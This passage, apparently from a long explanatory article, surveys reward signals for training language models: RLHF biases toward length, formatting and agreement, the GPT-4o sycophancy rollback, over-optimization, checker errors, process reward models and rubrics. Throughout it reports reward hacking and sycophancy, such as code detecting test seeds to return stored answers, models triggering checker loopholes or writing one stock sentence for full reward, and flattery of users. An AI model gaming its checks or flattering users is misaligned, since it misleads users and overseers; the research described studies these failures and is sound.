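When a task required the model to use only the text in the prompt, as in summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues list remaining faults, including long, hedging answers to simple questions and a tendency to accept false premises.

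### Length, formatting and confidence

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen their summaries get longer, an early sign that reward models learn to reward more than quality. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested RLHF on three datasets and concluded that it relies to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Raters may have good reason to choose a longer answer, because it often contains more information. But a reward model is trained only on which answer they chose, so it can learn to reward the extra words instead of the extra information.

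Formatting has a stronger effect than length in some tests. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and AI judges favoured answers with lists and similar structure 89.5% of the time, and wordier answers 60.1% of the time. In the same study, the miscalibration rate was above 50% for both vague answers and jargon. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", can raise a score. *BiasReducer* (2026) also lists confidence, meaning a preference for assertive wording whether or not the answer is right.

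The direction of these biases can differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be made much longer while staying correct. An older reward model gave padded answers higher scores, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief or praising weak work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure. Llama 2's accuracy dropped by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

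The team then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as being more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

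The reward model behind Claude 2 sometimes scored a persuasive false answer above a true one. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, using answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

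More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is modest and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries to capture diverse values. Some of the largest margins were on true claims, where agreeing was appropriate.

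The datasets differ most where agreement does harm. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what question they answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their preferences can still learn to agree in general.

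### How training amplifies a small bias

A small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the model. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores those answers half a point above corrections. The optimum under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β). The model then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 65% of the time at β = 0.25. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 2.7% at β = 0.5, so the same bias has little effect on a model that rarely endorses the false belief before training.

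Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Reward training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than other answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to having a higher average reward. When it is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

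To see how common such a bias is, they took many factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers written by a model. As n grew, agreement rose on the questions where it had scored higher and fell on the others. Training on a reward model can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy and reduce others. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar mixture in Claude 2. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during its reward training, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes.

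How much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from this stage is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence, including a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy, and an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models that didn't replicate on OpenAI's. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the saved versions of three open models after each stage. The preference stage used DPO or a related method. The table gives the average sycophancy rate of the three models:

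| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Flatters or shields the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training raised the rate at which models sided with the user in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest single increase after supervised fine-tuning came after preference training, in a stage with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's rate rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

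These results are strong evidence that human preferences are not the main source in open models of this kind. They are weaker evidence about models that go through heavy reinforcement learning against a learned reward. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on preferences learned by earlier models, because developers often use existing models to write the example answers, and those models may have had preference training.

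### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

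The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

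OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, so, like the new reward, it counted flattery that users enjoyed as an improvement. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive. Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well.

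### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can also give high scores to answers that no rater would endorse. It learns from a limited set of answers, but the language model is then trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in that set. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

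Measuring overoptimization takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of its choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and checked the results with the gold model.

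The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the learned score continued to climb. Two simple curves fit the change in the gold score, R:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the learned score stops tracking the gold score. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, returns to its starting level when d is 5, and then drops below it. The team chose the best-of-n curve after trying values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

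Random errors in the reward model can't explain the whole pattern. If the learned score were the true score plus well-behaved noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than expected. A fall in quality suggests that the model has moved to answers unlike those in the comparison data, where the features that used to indicate a good answer no longer do. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the comparison data, and the reward model would then learn to reward length without limit.

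Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. In this set-up, the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

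DPO also overoptimizes, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

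√min(log M, K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model's distance from its starting point grow no faster than log M, because beyond that they are optimizing errors. The team tested the effect of M with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the predicted curve fit the results closely. These experiments involved no people and selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the exact numbers may not carry over to full RLHF.

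### What the remedies fix

Developers can train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. Such an ensemble helps with errors that differ between models, but not with a bias that all of them learned from the same raters. Aouad and colleagues cite research that found ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

A length penalty subtracts points for long answers. It shortens them, but the 2024 study of DPO-type methods found that it didn't relieve over-optimization and might have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can happen. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a learned reward, with and without a length penalty. With the penalty, the model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without it,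 confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When the model could no longer score well by writing long answers, training apparently pushed it towards confident wording, which the reward model also scored highly.

Standard tests of reward models can miss this because they use a fixed set of answers instead of those the model writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend checking the optimized model's answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. The same caution applies to the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, which is just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. They prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, but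 it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses over-optimization more directly. Developers stop partway, ask people to compare the model's latest answers, and train a new reward model on data that includes these unfamiliar answers before going on. Gao and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the final gold score. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Because a doesn't change, ordinary noise in the reward model remains.

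New data from the same raters won't remove a preference they really have. More thumbs-up votes from ChatGPT users would probably have kept rewarding agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative group of raters and rebalancing the comparisons, so that cases where the user is wrong don't teach the model to agree. The near-zero margin in Community Alignment suggests this could work, but they didn't train a model on the rebalanced data.

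## Rewards from checking the answer or its steps

When a program can check an answer, developers don't need raters or a reward model. The program compares a number with an answer key, runs code against tests or checks a formal proof, and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. Length and flattery don't raise it. But a pass proves less than people often assume, and training can magnify a checker's mistakes.

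### What a pass certifies

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer in mathematics | The answer matches the key | Whether the key is right, and whether the working is sound or clear |
| Tests for code | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, readability and unrequested changes |
| Formal proof | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement matches the intended problem, and whether a person could follow the proof |

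The prompt for a mathematics problem usually tells the model to put its answer in a marked box so that the checker can find it. The checker extracts the contents and standardizes the spacing and notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker that then makes up to three comparisons: it looks for an exact match with the key, then for a number within a small tolerance, and finally uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal. This lets 0.5 match 1/2. Because the checker compares only final answers, a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

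For code, the training software runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A task may have only a few tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, has about three per task, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026).

For a formal proof, the model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. This covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, but someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checked evidence of a fault. One problem required that no smaller number be a period of a pattern, but didn't exclude zero, which always counts as a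 period. This made its assumptions contradictory, so Lean would have accepted a proof of anything. The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with rewards, pass without the normal kernel check.

Tan trained a model to write verified Dafny programs. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model learned to satisfy specifications that were too weak to require the intended program. Tan then filtered out tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs using the verifier's feedback. In that run, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

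A correct result is also weak evidence that the accompanying explanation is faithful. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies decisions under policies written as code, where a program can check the stated reasons as well as the decision. A check of the decision alone picked an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

### Right answers rejected, wrong ones accepted

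Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on one of the harder sets. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

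Checkers often reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Xin rewrote thousands of correct answers without changing their meaning, and four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Spacing and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused 93% of the failures for one popular checker in its default configuration. Models don't produce these rewrites as often as the test did, so the figures don't show how much reward a real training run would lose. Xin also found that the three-comparison checker accepted wrong answers. It allows an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, and it accepted every off-by-one answer to problems with larger answers.

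Tests can pass wrong code and fail correct code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, and Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input described in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks.

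These attackers were trying to fool the tests, so Rajan also examined 873 passing attempts from the data used to train an open coding model. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One of these detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports such tests in at least 59.4% of the problems it audited. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken in some way. It explains that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests can require details missing from the task description.

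A language model used as a checker can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but it may accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one comparison on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

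### What checker errors do to training

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

For the two checkers above, J is 0.90 with fixed rules and 0.50 with the language model. If their errors were random, both would train the model toward correct answers, but the language-model checker would give a weaker signal. At J = 0 the model would learn nothing, and below 0 it would learn to give wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed.

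Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and altered a perfect checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

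The number of errors at the start didn't predict these outcomes. A rare error can become common once the model learns that it earns reward. Learning can also stall when nearly every answer earns the same reward, because the model then has little left to learn from. This happened when Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept answers that were nearly right. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected a common way of writing formulas, the model stopped using it and eventually caught up.

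Zhang found that the errors in an ordinary set of tests can be much less damaging. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests and the other using a much larger set, with about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps, their scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 percentage points, even though nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. All 55 programs in one large group of these were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. One might still emerge with a larger model or a longer run.

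Gupta and Joshi reconcile such results by arguing that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This also explains why a more accurate checker isn't always a better reward. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rule-based checker, and it averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Having a small language model review the answers the checker rejected raised the average to 57.3%. The team then fine-tuned a reviewer to judge answers more accurately, but the model in training learned to produce answers that the reviewer wrongly accepted, and the best average was 55.6%. Still, rules alone aren't enough for some tasks, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

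In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers can't, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training. A right answer and a wrongly accepted one both score 1, so developers can't distinguish them by their rewards. They propose auditing some answers with a more reliable source and using the results to correct the training.

### Grading the steps

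An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A process reward also depends on the steps that lead to it. The steps are usually scored by a process reward model, a network that reads the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step. Developers train it on solutions with a label for each step. People can supply the labels, or software can generate them by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

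Developers can use the scores to give good steps a higher advantage than bad ones, or combine them into one score for the whole solution. The last score is the natural choice if the network has learned to estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score is the natural choice if it has learned to identify the first error. Step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 would give 0.8 by the first rule and 0.3 by the second. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that developers also use these models to choose among finished answers and to guide a search through possible next steps.

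The best-known early result comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions to each problem in a test sample. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. The team used the scores to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

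Process rewards can deny credit to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and can show where a long solution went wrong. An outcome reward alone also penalizes the sound steps before a mistake. Supporters of outcome rewards argue that final answers are easier to check and harder to fake, and that the model can learn useful steps on its own. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) supports the last point in a simple setting. The model receives the links of two separate chains in mixed order and must give the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The paper proves that a reward for the final token alone can teach the model to follow the chain link by link, given suitable training data.

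The results therefore depend heavily on whether the step grader stays accurate once a model trains against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a larger grader from Qwen, which looks for the first error, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which received full reward because it contains no mistake.

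To see what the Skywork grader was rewarding, the team rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The model still got almost every training problem wrong, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

This test was harsh because such a small model could solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance to earn reward legitimately. But these graders had looked reliable in a simpler test, where rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed their scores. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork grader's by only 0.15.

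The evidence favours using process reward models to supplement an outcome check, not as the only reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model only when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong and an outcome reward therefore gives no signal. This method avoided the exploitation that appeared when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward. Formal proof is an exception, because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step exactly.

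### Soft scores for partly checkable tasks

Many requests have several requirements and no single right answer. A user might ask for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn each prompt into a checklist, have a language model judge whether the answer meets each item, and use the fraction met as the reward. An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3, whereas a pass-or-fail check would give it 0.

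Averaging can also reduce noise. The variance of one yes-or-no judgement can be as high as 1/4, while the average of K independent judgements has a variance of at most 1/(4K). With five items, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The gain is smaller if the judge often makes the same mistake on several items. Partial credit also rewards incomplete answers, so the checklist helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. In the team's experiments, checklist rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that programs can check exactly.

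The method failed when the model being trained also served as the judge. The model could raise its reward by approving more answers instead of writing better ones, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. To prevent this, Dash and colleagues also trained the judge on labelled examples and penalized it for approving too readily.

### Ordinary text as the answer key

Developers can also do without a separate checker by using the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model writes some reasoning z about a prompt x and then an answer, and only the reference answer y* earns a reward of 1. The average reward is

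J = Σ π(z | x) π(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning. Instead of having the model write an answer and checking it, the software can reward the reasoning with π(y* | x, z), the probability it gives to the reference answer. The average is the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called VeriFree that does this, and a related one, RLPR, that averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, against 61% for a rule-based checker. These methods still give too little credit to correct answers in different words.

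The reference doesn't have to be the answer to a question. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about what comes next in an ordinary text and earns a reward if its guess matches. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a thought for how much it improves the prediction:

r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far)

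In the earlier example "Rain fell overnight", the model gave "overnight" a probability of 0.1. A thought that raised this to 0.3 would earn a reward of log 3, or 1.10, and one that lowered it to 0.05 would earn −0.69. Every position in every document could supply such a reward without labels or a checker, but writing a thought before a token takes far more computation than just predicting the token.

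Later work combines the two kinds of training in other ways. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) adds written thoughts to pretraining text, trains a model to predict both the text and the thoughts, and then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to think before predicting the next passage. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses rewards to adjust the probability the model gives an answer's text without the prompt, as if the answer were a pretraining document. The resulting updates change the model in much the same direction as ordinary reward training, and lowering the probability of wrong answers worked especially well. Training this way first and then switching to ordinary reward training outperformed strong alternatives.

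Such methods combine prediction and reward. In *RLP*, the model learns from scores for thoughts it wrote itself, as in reward training, but a thought scores well when it makes human text more likely, which is the goal of pretraining. The exact reward also affects which answers the model learns to give. In the earlier Australian example, a reward based on log probability would keep the model's probability for Canberra at 60%, matching the text, while a reward of 1 for matching the text would push it towards always giving the more common answer, even if that were Sydney.

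## Rewards from written criteria and AI judges

A request for medical advice or a research plan can have many good answers, and no program can reliably tell them from bad ones. Developers can still write a list of what a good answer should contain, called a rubric, and have a language model, called an AI judge, check for each item. This lets them use reward training on many tasks that have no exact check. But someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts, and the judge has to apply it correctly.

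### From general principles to a rubric for each prompt

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is an early form of the idea. People wrote a short list of general principles, such as preferring the less harmful response. A model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The developers used these choices instead of human judgements of harm to train a reward model, but people still judged helpfulness. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count Constitutional AI among the first efforts to turn unstated ideas of quality into explicit criteria. However, the reward model still gave each answer a single number, which didn't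 show what the answer had done well or badly.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made the criteria much more specific. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science, each with a reference answer. A strong model read each prompt and its reference answer, then wrote a separate rubric for that prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model classified each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, and optional ones cover useful extras. Pitfalls are common mistakes or omissions for that particular question.

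An AI judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. With cⱼ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion and an exact check.

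One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. Here is that rubric cut down to four criteria, with two possible answers:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
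|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation of the full 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Warns of the danger of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer B wins even though it omits the safety warning. Without the optional remark, which is worth only 0.3, B would have scored 0.59 and lost. GRPO then enlarges the difference because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers in a group resemble A and half resemble B, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if A had scored 0 and B had scored 1.

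### What the criteria add

To find out whether rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards. The simplest alternative was a judge that read the answer and gave it one overall score from 1 to 10. Another judge gave the same kind of score but could also see the reference answer. The team tested the models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, after training on other prompts from the same collection:

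| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the judge something definite to look for. A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 percentage points, a rubric alone by 8.1, and a rubric written using the reference answer by 12.0. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best automatically generated ones, even though physicians had also written the test's criteria.

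In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which the team found easier to interpret but brittle, so the benefit comes more from stating the criteria than from adding up points. In another comparison, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

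Gunjal and colleagues trained on their own medical and science prompts and found that using rubrics for the reward, rather than a single overall score, gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain could come from learning to score well with that particular judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that test is multiple choice.

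### Weights and vetoes

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for any failure by meeting enough other criteria. That is reasonable for a missing example or an awkward layout, but not for a dangerous omission. In the bicarbonate example, raising the weight of the warning from 0.9 to 1.1 would put answer A ahead, but adding one more optional criterion that only B met would put B ahead again.

With a veto, a model can't make up for a violation by earning credit elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a model that answers questions about images. Ordinary criteria earn partial credit in proportion to their weights. Avoiding a pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture, earns nothing, but a confirmed violation cancels the credit for both the criteria and the final answer. Under this rule, answer A in the medical example would have a rubric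 score of 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.50. Answer B would have scored 2.0 / 2.0, but the veto reduces its score to 0.

Vetoes make the judge's mistakes do more harm. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time and a rubric has three pitfalls, about 14% of good answers will get a reward of 0. A veto can also stall learning when a model leaves out a required warning in all its answers to a prompt. Every reward is then 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from, whereas a weighted sum would still give the better answers higher rewards. These problems are a reason to limit vetoes to a few serious failures that the judge can recognise reliably. Tian and colleagues don't count a failed call to the judge as a violation.

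Their model averaged 68.0% across a set of visual tests, compared with 66.3% for a copy rewarded only for its final answer. A version trained with the rubric scores added into one number for the whole answer averaged 67.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the veto, and the two main runs also used different batch sizes. The copy rewarded only for its final answer still did better on some tests, including one on reasoning about scientific charts. Tian and colleagues think this may reflect a mismatch between the rubrics and what those tests measure.

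Partial credit also has a cost when the real aim is an answer that meets every requirement. Dash and colleagues, who trained models on checklists of requirements, worked out when a checklist is sure to give a better training signal than one pass-or-fail verdict. Take an answer that meets a fraction s of K requirements but not all of them, so its reward should be 0. Suppose the judge approves a requirement the answer meets with probability t and one it fails with probability f, and its errors are independent. The checklist gives the more accurate update if

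(f + (t − f)s)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F

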